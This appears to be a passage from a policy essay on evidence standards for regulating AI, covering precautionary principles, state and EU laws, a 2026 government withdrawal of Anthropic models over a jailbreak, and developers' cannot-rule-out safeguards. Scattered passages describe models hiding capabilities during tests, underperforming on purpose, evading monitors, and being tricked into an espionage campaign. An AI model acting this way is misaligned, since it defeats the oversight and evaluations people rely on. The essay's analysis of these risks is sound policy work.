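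The best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argues that the available evidence is biased, so a high standard of evidence leads regulators to neglect some risks systematically. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also know more about harms that are easy to measure, such as openly offensive text, than about subtler ones, and there is no data on harms without precedent. The paper doesn't oppose using evidence, and it grants that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do.

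Casper and colleagues warn that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer existed in the 1950s, but the first American rule, a mild warning on cigarette packs, came only in 1966. One tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Fossil fuel companies likewise stressed uncertainty in public while their own researchers forecast global warming fairly accurately.

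These precedents are good evidence that companies may hide what they know, but weaker evidence that today's warnings about AI are correct. Researchers had already counted deaths from smoking by the time the tobacco companies were disputing the harm, and nobody has a comparable count for AI catastrophes. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are also famous because the warnings turned out to be right, so they can't show how often such warnings are wrong. The precedents therefore make a stronger case for requiring AI developers to disclose their research than for banning a model.

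Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers who had called for a high standard of evidence had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. These ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

More recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that industry will overwhelm regulators with its own research. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities and others had sent to US agencies about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little sign that public comments alone let companies control what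 regulators know. However, comments are only one way for companies to inform regulators, and the study could not measure what companies know but leave out.

Advocates of early regulation also point out that some disasters are predictable the first time. Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt in 1980 although it had been quiet for over a century. The example is less helpful than it looks because geologists had seen many other volcanoes erupt and understood a good deal about why they do. Narayanan and Kapoor think we lack comparable experience and understanding for AI.

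After the veto, Newsom asked three senior academics to lead a study of how California should regulate AI, which resulted in *The California Report*. The report adopts the language of evidence-based policy but rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive damage. They would let policymakers also use simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They do not endorse the most extreme forecasts, but say that if those forecasts are right, the harm from inaction would be extremely high.

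One precedent cited for AI policy is the British government's Stern Review, which estimated that cutting greenhouse gases would cost about 1% of world output a year and that failing to act could cost 5% to 20%. Climate scientists could base such estimates on physics and long records of temperature. Simulations and tests can show what an AI model can do, but there is no accepted theory for converting that into an expected loss.

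Narayanan and Kapoor make this their main objection. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability only with the frequency of similar past events, a trusted theory, or a good forecasting record. There are no past events similar to human extinction by AI, and there is no trusted theory of it. A good record wouldn't help much either, because it is hard to tell from a record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. If one forecaster always gave the true probability and another did the same but never went below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts, by one common scoring method, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

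They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers. Multiplying a made-up probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, as in Pascal's wager, where even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

This is a strong argument against treating a forecast of extinction as a measurement, but a weaker one for leaving developers alone, because a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict liberty. That is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, and people who put more weight on preventing catastrophe will reject it. The argument also applies less to cyberattack than to extinction, since there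 are many past attacks to learn from.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, proposes resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main defence against catastrophic risks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which the same writers published with the institute in May 2026 after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, defends the same position. It accepts that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But it argues that restrictions can gain at most a few months, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, and that governments should instead spend the effort on finding and fixing weak systems. It notes that programmers have for years had free tools that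 find flaws on a superhuman scale, and that defenders came to rely on them.

A few months could still be valuable, because resilience takes time to build. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, saying that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies and organisations to act, and that the US government has so far done little of the work. By 2026, the practical disagreement was narrower than the slogans suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor, like the other two groups, wanted more transparency and auditing. The hardest question left was whether a government should be able to keep a model off the market.

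### False alarms

Regulators can wait too long, as with tobacco and fossil fuels, but they can also act on a danger that doesn't exist. In *The Precautionary Principle and False Alarms* (2013), a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. Most turned out to be real risks, open questions, or scares that had never led to regulation. Hansen and Tickner judged only four to be genuine regulatory false alarms. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Another was the restriction of saccharin, a sweetener that caused cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not apply to people.

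The count shows that critics often use the label carelessly, but four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions turn out to be mistaken, because the 88 cases are a collection of complaints, not a sample of regulations. A risk can also be real and still not justify what a government spends on it. The Year 2000 problem, as John Quiggin describes it, would be classed as a real risk, even though most of the money spent on it may have been wasted. And if a rule discourages a company from developing a useful product, nobody will learn that the product would have been safe.

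Even if the true rate of false alarms were as low as 5%, regulators might still have set the wrong standard. A precaution taken at a 2% chance of harm should turn out to be unnecessary 49 times out of 50. When the possible loss is much larger than the cost of prevention, a regulator who almost never raises a false alarm is probably waiting for too much evidence.

### Policies that generate evidence

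When evidence is lacking, a government can pass rules whose main purpose is to produce it. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation now.

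They propose 15 such measures for AI, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting on risk assessments, letting outsiders test models, and protecting employees who reveal violations. By their count, only one of the 15, a government AI institute, was fully in place in the United States in February 2025. Companies disclosed little voluntarily. A 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave major developers average transparency scores of 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on society.

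A regulator can use the threshold rule to calculate what further evidence is worth. If the probability of the harm is 1%, the regulator should not take the precaution that costs 1 and averts half of a loss of 100, because the threshold is 2%. A perfect test that revealed in time whether the harm was coming would have a 1% chance of leading the regulator to act, which would save 50 at a cost of 1. The test is therefore worth 0.01 × 49, or 0.49, nearly half the cost of the precaution. At a probability of 2%, it would be worth 0.98. Real tests are worth less because they are far from perfect, and a test is worth nothing if its result could not change anyone's decision.

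Process rules also face good objections. Reporting takes staff time, although Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. Some people fear that disclosure will lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, which is the point of collecting it. In practice, companies can also learn to write reports that reveal nothing. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, in case the documents turn up in court. Mandatory reports therefore need someone with the access and expertise to check them.

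### Commitments triggered by a finding

Another middle course is to decide in advance what to do if particular evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky describes this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer might promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release the model until it has safeguards that reliably prevent this. If no model ever reaches that point, the commitment requires little of the developer beyond running the tests.

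If-then commitments let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. A sceptic who thinks a dangerous capability is decades away can accept a rule that will probably not apply until then, and someone who expects the capability next year is protected if it arrives that soon. These commitments also make the standard harder to change later, because everyone has agreed in advance on what would count as evidence. Several developers have adopted capability thresholds of this kind.

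The approach depends on tests that detect the capability before it does harm. If a model's abilities jump between tests, or if the model recognises a test and hides what it can do, it may have the capability without anyone knowing. The developer usually runs the tests and judges the results, even though it loses money if they show that the model has the capability. A promise to delay a release is also hardest to keep when a competitor has just released something similar, and a company can rewrite a voluntary promise.

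### Laws that apply before harm

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, follows much of *The California Report*'s advice. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do if it could. This makes a company's own if-then commitments binding, although the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the changes. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to get state permission before releasing a model.

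New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties from January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. These audits partly address the objection that companies assess their own work.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August.

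| Law | Main duties before harm occurs | Outside check on the developer | Can the regulator keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework | No audit required | No licence needed |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | No annual audit required | No licence needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | Annual independent audit from 2028 | No licence needed |
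| EU AI Act | Evaluate models and reduce serious risks | The Commission can evaluate models | It can restrict market access |

None of these laws makes a regulator wait for a disaster. The three state laws mostly regulate process, so justifying them takes little evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The EU's power to restrict a model is substantive, so using it should require stronger evidence.

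### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used a much stronger power in June 2026, with much less procedure. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for advanced models and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

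The evidence was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly found it in Fable 5. The two sides described it very differently (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. According to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, officials felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough, and one account called the export controls "a last resort".

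Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which a jailbreak technique was used to find a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

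If Anthropic's account is right, r was very small, because attackers could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have prevented hardly any harm, however worried officials were about cyberattacks in general. If Sacks's account is right, the jailbreak gave access to abilities that other public models lacked, and r could have been large. The government may also have had evidence that it did not share. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government has never published its reasons.

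Option value is a better defence of the government's action. Anthropic could switch the models back on at any time, whereas nobody could undo a serious attack, so a brief suspension while experts checked the finding might have been sensible even on thin evidence. But the downsides were large too. Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity. In late June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Fortune, 2026).

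The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department that withdrew the model as unsafe also judged its safeguards to be very good.

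The withdrawal had all three features that Narayanan and Kapoor had used a month earlier to define an extraordinary intervention. It restricted a product because of a harm that had not occurred. It burdened a company and its customers rather than the criminals who might misuse the model. It also bypassed the normal rulemaking process. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on a power to require export licences by letter, without public consultation, which it had used before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

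On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary framework had become a licensing system that Congress had not authorized. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety.

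There is wide agreement that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Anthropic itself agrees, provided the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and court review. Such a law could also specify in advance what finding would justify a restriction, for example that a jailbreak gives ordinary users an ability that no other public model offers. The administration had still not published its framework as of 13 October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so developers could not know what evidence would lead it to withdraw another model.

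## Planning on an assumption without believing it

The officials who withdrew Fable 5 may have believed it was dangerous, or may only have been unwilling to take the chance. An organisation that prepares for a danger without claiming that it is real, or even probable, is using a planning assumption. Nuclear regulators, central banks and emergency planners have worked this way for years, and AI developers now apply some of their strictest safeguards on the same basis.

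### Belief and acceptance

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. Someone who believes a proposition is disposed to feel that it is true when they think about it. Someone who accepts it has adopted a policy of using it as a premise in some context, whether or not it feels true. People can choose what to accept but not what to believe. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent while privately doubting it.

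Michael Bratman's *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, also from 1992, gives an example closer to official planning. Someone about to start a building project has a range of cost estimates and must decide whether to do all the work at once or begin with part of it. Running out of money halfway would be very bad, so they take it for granted that the cost will be at the top of the range. If a friend then offered a bet on the final cost, they would name a lower figure. They believe the same thing about the cost in both cases, but a plan and a bet have different purposes. Bratman thinks accepting a premise in this way can be rational, for instance when one kind of error is much worse than the other, or when several people have to plan on the same premise.

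A forecast states how probable something is, so later events can show how good the forecaster is. A builder who reserves enough money to cover the top estimate is making a planning assumption, not a forecast, so a lower final cost doesn't show that they forecast badly. The assumption may still have been a bad one if holding that much in reserve cost more than the protection was worth. A planning assumption therefore has to be probable enough to justify acting on it, given the consequences of error, and that probability can be far below 50%.

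The distinction between planning on an assumption and believing it is also easy to abuse. An official who is asked for evidence can reply that the danger is only an assumption, then present it as a fact when requesting more money.

### Attackers, recessions and pandemics

In nuclear security, the planning assumption is called the design basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets it by regulation for American power plants. The public version describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have an insider's help, and may use vehicle bombs or attack the plant's computers. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. The NRC does not claim that any such group is planning an attack. It limits the threat to what a private security force can reasonably be expected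 to handle, and leaves attacks by foreign states to the government.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review intelligence about possible attackers, and the agency made its assumption about them more severe in 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, faulted that revision because the NRC had dropped some weapons from its staff's draft after the nuclear industry objected. This made it look as if the assumption depended on what companies thought they could defend against, when it was supposed to describe what terrorists could do.

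Each year the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describes an imaginary recession, called the "severely adverse" scenario, and calculates how much large banks would lose in it. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about a third. The Federal Reserve says the scenario is not a forecast. Under its guidelines, unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, and to at least 10%, so the imaginary recession is steeper when the real economy is doing well. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so a harsher assumption costs banks money.

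Even a severe scenario can be too mild. The 2020 scenario also had unemployment peaking at 10%, but within three months of its publication the actual rate was close to 15%. The Federal Reserve quickly ran extra tests with harsher assumptions. The banks survived, helped by enormous government support for households and businesses.

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. Government departments write one for each major risk they are responsible for, and the Cabinet Office combines them in a national assessment. The Cabinet Office used to revise the assessment about every two years but has moved towards updating individual risks as the evidence changes.

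In the 2017 public register, the reasonable worst case was up to 750,000 deaths for a flu pandemic, but only several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths for a new infectious disease. Covid-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The planners had prepared for a severe pandemic, but they had assumed it would be flu.

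### The cannot-rule-out rule

AI developers have a planning assumption of their own. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, a developer applies the safeguards for a dangerous capability as soon as its tests fail to rule out that capability. This shifts the burden of proof to showing that the capability is absent. An inconclusive test leads to stricter safeguards, whereas it would leave the ordinary ones in place if the developer waited for proof of danger.

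The cannot-rule-out rule matters most when a test is much better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at showing that it has one. Suppose that 10% of new models have a dangerous capability, and that all of them pass a certain test, as do half of the models that lack it. A model that fails the test then certainly lacks the capability, but one that passes has only an 18% chance of having it. A developer who follows the rule would add safeguards to a model that passes, while one who needed proof of danger would not.

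No test excludes anything with complete certainty, so the developer can't follow the rule literally and has to decide how small a chance is small enough to ignore. In the decisions described below, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a number for this threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required these safeguards for any model that could substantially help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic explained that the policy also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was far enough below that threshold.

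Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but could not clear this one. Kaplan told TIME's Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." Anthropic accepted, in Cohen's sense, that the model was risky, since it planned on that assumption without claiming to know it was true.

The safeguards included separate AI systems that scanned prompts and answers for help with weapons, and a reward for anyone who found a jailbreak that defeated all the protections at once. Anthropic also adopted more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's parameters. Because the parameters make up a very large file, the limit would slow a thief down and make the theft easier to catch. The company said it might remove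 or adjust these protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

Anthropic had some evidence of danger. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher, and made far fewer critical errors, than those who had only the internet. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. A 2024 laboratory pilot with an earlier version of Claude found no benefit, but with only eight participants it was very unlikely to detect one.

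Larger studies have not settled the matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus. Access to AI models did not significantly change how many completed them. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances of success. The benefit was clear on computer-based tasks, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

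By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

### OpenAI and "High" capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "High" and the more severe "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are required even during development.

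OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it expected the trend to continue and was therefore "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" capability.

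This was a planning assumption rather than a finding, since OpenAI still tested each model separately. In its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable at cybersecurity but did not reach High. OpenAI's Fouad Matin also played down the immediate danger in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. He was worried about models that could keep working for long periods, but said defended networks would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily".

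In February 2026, OpenAI put the assumption into practice with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High capability in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this was the first model to pass all three of the company's main cyber tests, which covered capture-the-flag challenges, flaws in web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. For example, the simulated network had no defenders who might interrupt an attack, and the web test provided little evidence about flaws in operating systems. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model needed them.

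### Astra and "Critical" capability

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

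The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and let some training and testing continue under stricter isolation. It also began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever Astra worked as an agent. These steps satisfied the halt clause only if the new controls met a Critical standard, and the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leaders.

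The precautions took considerable time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, so not all of this resulted from the assumption about Astra.

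Further tests confirmed the assumption within 25 days. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

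The conclusion still involved some judgement. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert trials OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. But the evidence was far stronger than on 7 August, and a developer that had waited for it would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under weaker controls.

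OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. One of the August safeguards had by then become less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. In tests without such instructions, it broke security rules less often than its predecessor.

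### Showing that a model can't do it

A developer that wants to release a model without the stricter safeguards needs to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Engineers would make this argument in a safety case, a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe. In an inability argument, the developer then tries to show that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

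Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which the developer must show that the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year. By the rule of three, showing this from a record of safe use would take 30 million years. An inability argument avoids the problem because it relies on tests of what the model can do. The sketch leaves one margin for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model and another for a limited amount of extra training. The safety case expires once either margin is used up, and the developer must then write a new one.

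In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It then reported that Gemini performed poorly on tests of both abilities.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praise its clarity but doubt, among other things, that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. These examples show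 that ordinary oversight can fail to stop a single bad change, though they don't show that a hostile model would go unnoticed.

The tests were the other weak point. Using likelihood-ratio reasoning, the reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not reliably do the particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. For instance, the model might have underperformed on purpose, or might do better with other tools. The reviewers also wanted the safety case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it, since Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the same abilities for commercial reasons.

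Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the model was not safe, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its inability argument to decide on a release or had published it only as research. Even so, a developer whose inability argument fails such a review cannot rule out the danger.

### Objections to the rule

Critics can fairly say that the rule sometimes triggers on weak tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because its performance was not consistent enough. OpenAI measured consistency with a web test, on which GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. The test ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. A threshold has to fall somewhere, and OpenAI considered other evidence too, but such a result does not establish a new danger. The best reply is that the rule exists because tests are weak. The rule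 also gives the developer a reason to fund better tests, because only they can justify lifting the safeguards.

Another worry is that developers will tighten safeguards and never relax them. Anthropic was still running and improving its ASL-3 protections nine months after it adopted them as a precaution, and OpenAI was still treating each new model as High in biology. This is partly reasonable, since newer models are usually more capable. But if every study ends after a stronger model has replaced the one it tested, no result will be recent enough to justify lifting a safeguard.

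The commitments behind the safeguards have been easier to loosen. Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time the company reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the company had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that version. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy again, separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It explained that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that admitting this is better than leaving in place promises the company would not keep, but warns that other developers may use it as an excuse. Anthropic's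 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

The rule can also serve as publicity, because a model that might be dangerous sounds impressive. OpenAI's December 2025 announcement also promoted Aardvark, its tool for finding software flaws. When the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The company said in its own documents only that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In Cohen's terms, the company had accepted the claim, and Altman presented it as something the company believed.

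A precaution that costs a company money is harder to dismiss as marketing. OpenAI delayed Astra and diverted computing power to monitoring it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also acknowledged its access limits would block some legitimate work by people repairing security flaws. The assumption therefore also burdens people who had no say in it.

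### What makes an assumption accountable

A planning assumption isn't refuted when the feared event fails to happen, so it needs other checks. The organisation that adopts the assumption should date it and write it down precisely enough that outsiders can tell what it covers. The organisation should also estimate what acting on the assumption will cost and who will pay, and say what evidence or event would lead it to abandon the assumption.

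| Assumption | Date | Published cost | What would retire it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's recession scenario | Every year | Reflected in each bank's capital requirement | The next year's scenario |
| Claude Opus 4 may pass the ASL-3 threshold | May 2025 | Described as reasonable, without a figure | A finding that it is below the threshold, with no test result specified |
| Each new OpenAI model could reach High | December 2025 | No figure | Not stated |
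| Astra may reach Critical | August 2026 | Delays, and monitoring at about 20% of the computing power it covers | Further testing, with no result specified |

The AI developers did well on the first two points, and OpenAI's figures for August 2026 are unusually specific. The developers were weakest on retirement. OpenAI also described High capability more broadly in December 2025 than in its framework, including models that could meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is a lower bar than automating them. A shifting definition makes it hard to say afterwards whether the assumption was reasonable.

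Anthropic could have said in May 2025 that it would lift the ASL-3 protections if a laboratory trial showed that AI made novices at most 1.25 times as likely to succeed. The trial Hong reports would not have met that standard, because its plausible range extended to 2.62. If AI made no difference, a trial would need roughly eight times as many people, or about 1,200, to bring the top of the range down to 1.25. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and newer models would probably appear before it finished. When no practical test could justify dropping an assumption in time, the organisation can still set a date when the assumption will lapse unless somebody argues for it again.

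## The assumptions made about AI-enabled cyberattack

OpenAI confirmed its assumption about Astra in less than a month because it could test the model. Governments have to wait to see what attackers do before they can check their assumptions about AI-enabled cyberattack. The NCSC has published forecasts on the subject since January 2024, and other authorities added their own warnings in 2026, so there is now a fair amount to check.

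### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, covered the next two years. It assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" in that time. Its example of transformative AI was artificial general intelligence, a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. This assumption let analysts forecast from the kinds of AI they already knew, whereas OpenAI's assumption about Astra prompted extra precautions. The NCSC advised readers to keep the assumption under review because a breakthrough could change how attackers write malware and exploit zero-days.

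The NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with studying targets and writing convincing emails. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and that sophisticated ones would be largely limited to groups with expertise, money and good training data. It also expected attackers to keep relying on human skill to move through a network once inside.

The agency was about right on the timing and on who would go first. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed took place in September 2025, and the company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. But the group needed no training data, because it tricked Anthropic's commercial model into doing the work. The model also moved through some victims' networks with little human help. Artificial general intelligence did not arrive in those two years, so the assumption held as written. However, reasoning models appeared in late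 2024 and AI hacking ability grew faster after that, so the forecast needed revising even without such a breakthrough.

The NCSC also said that an increase in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. Setting a test in advance was good practice, but this test is poor. Attacks can increase for many other reasons, and a gang that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people would not increase them.

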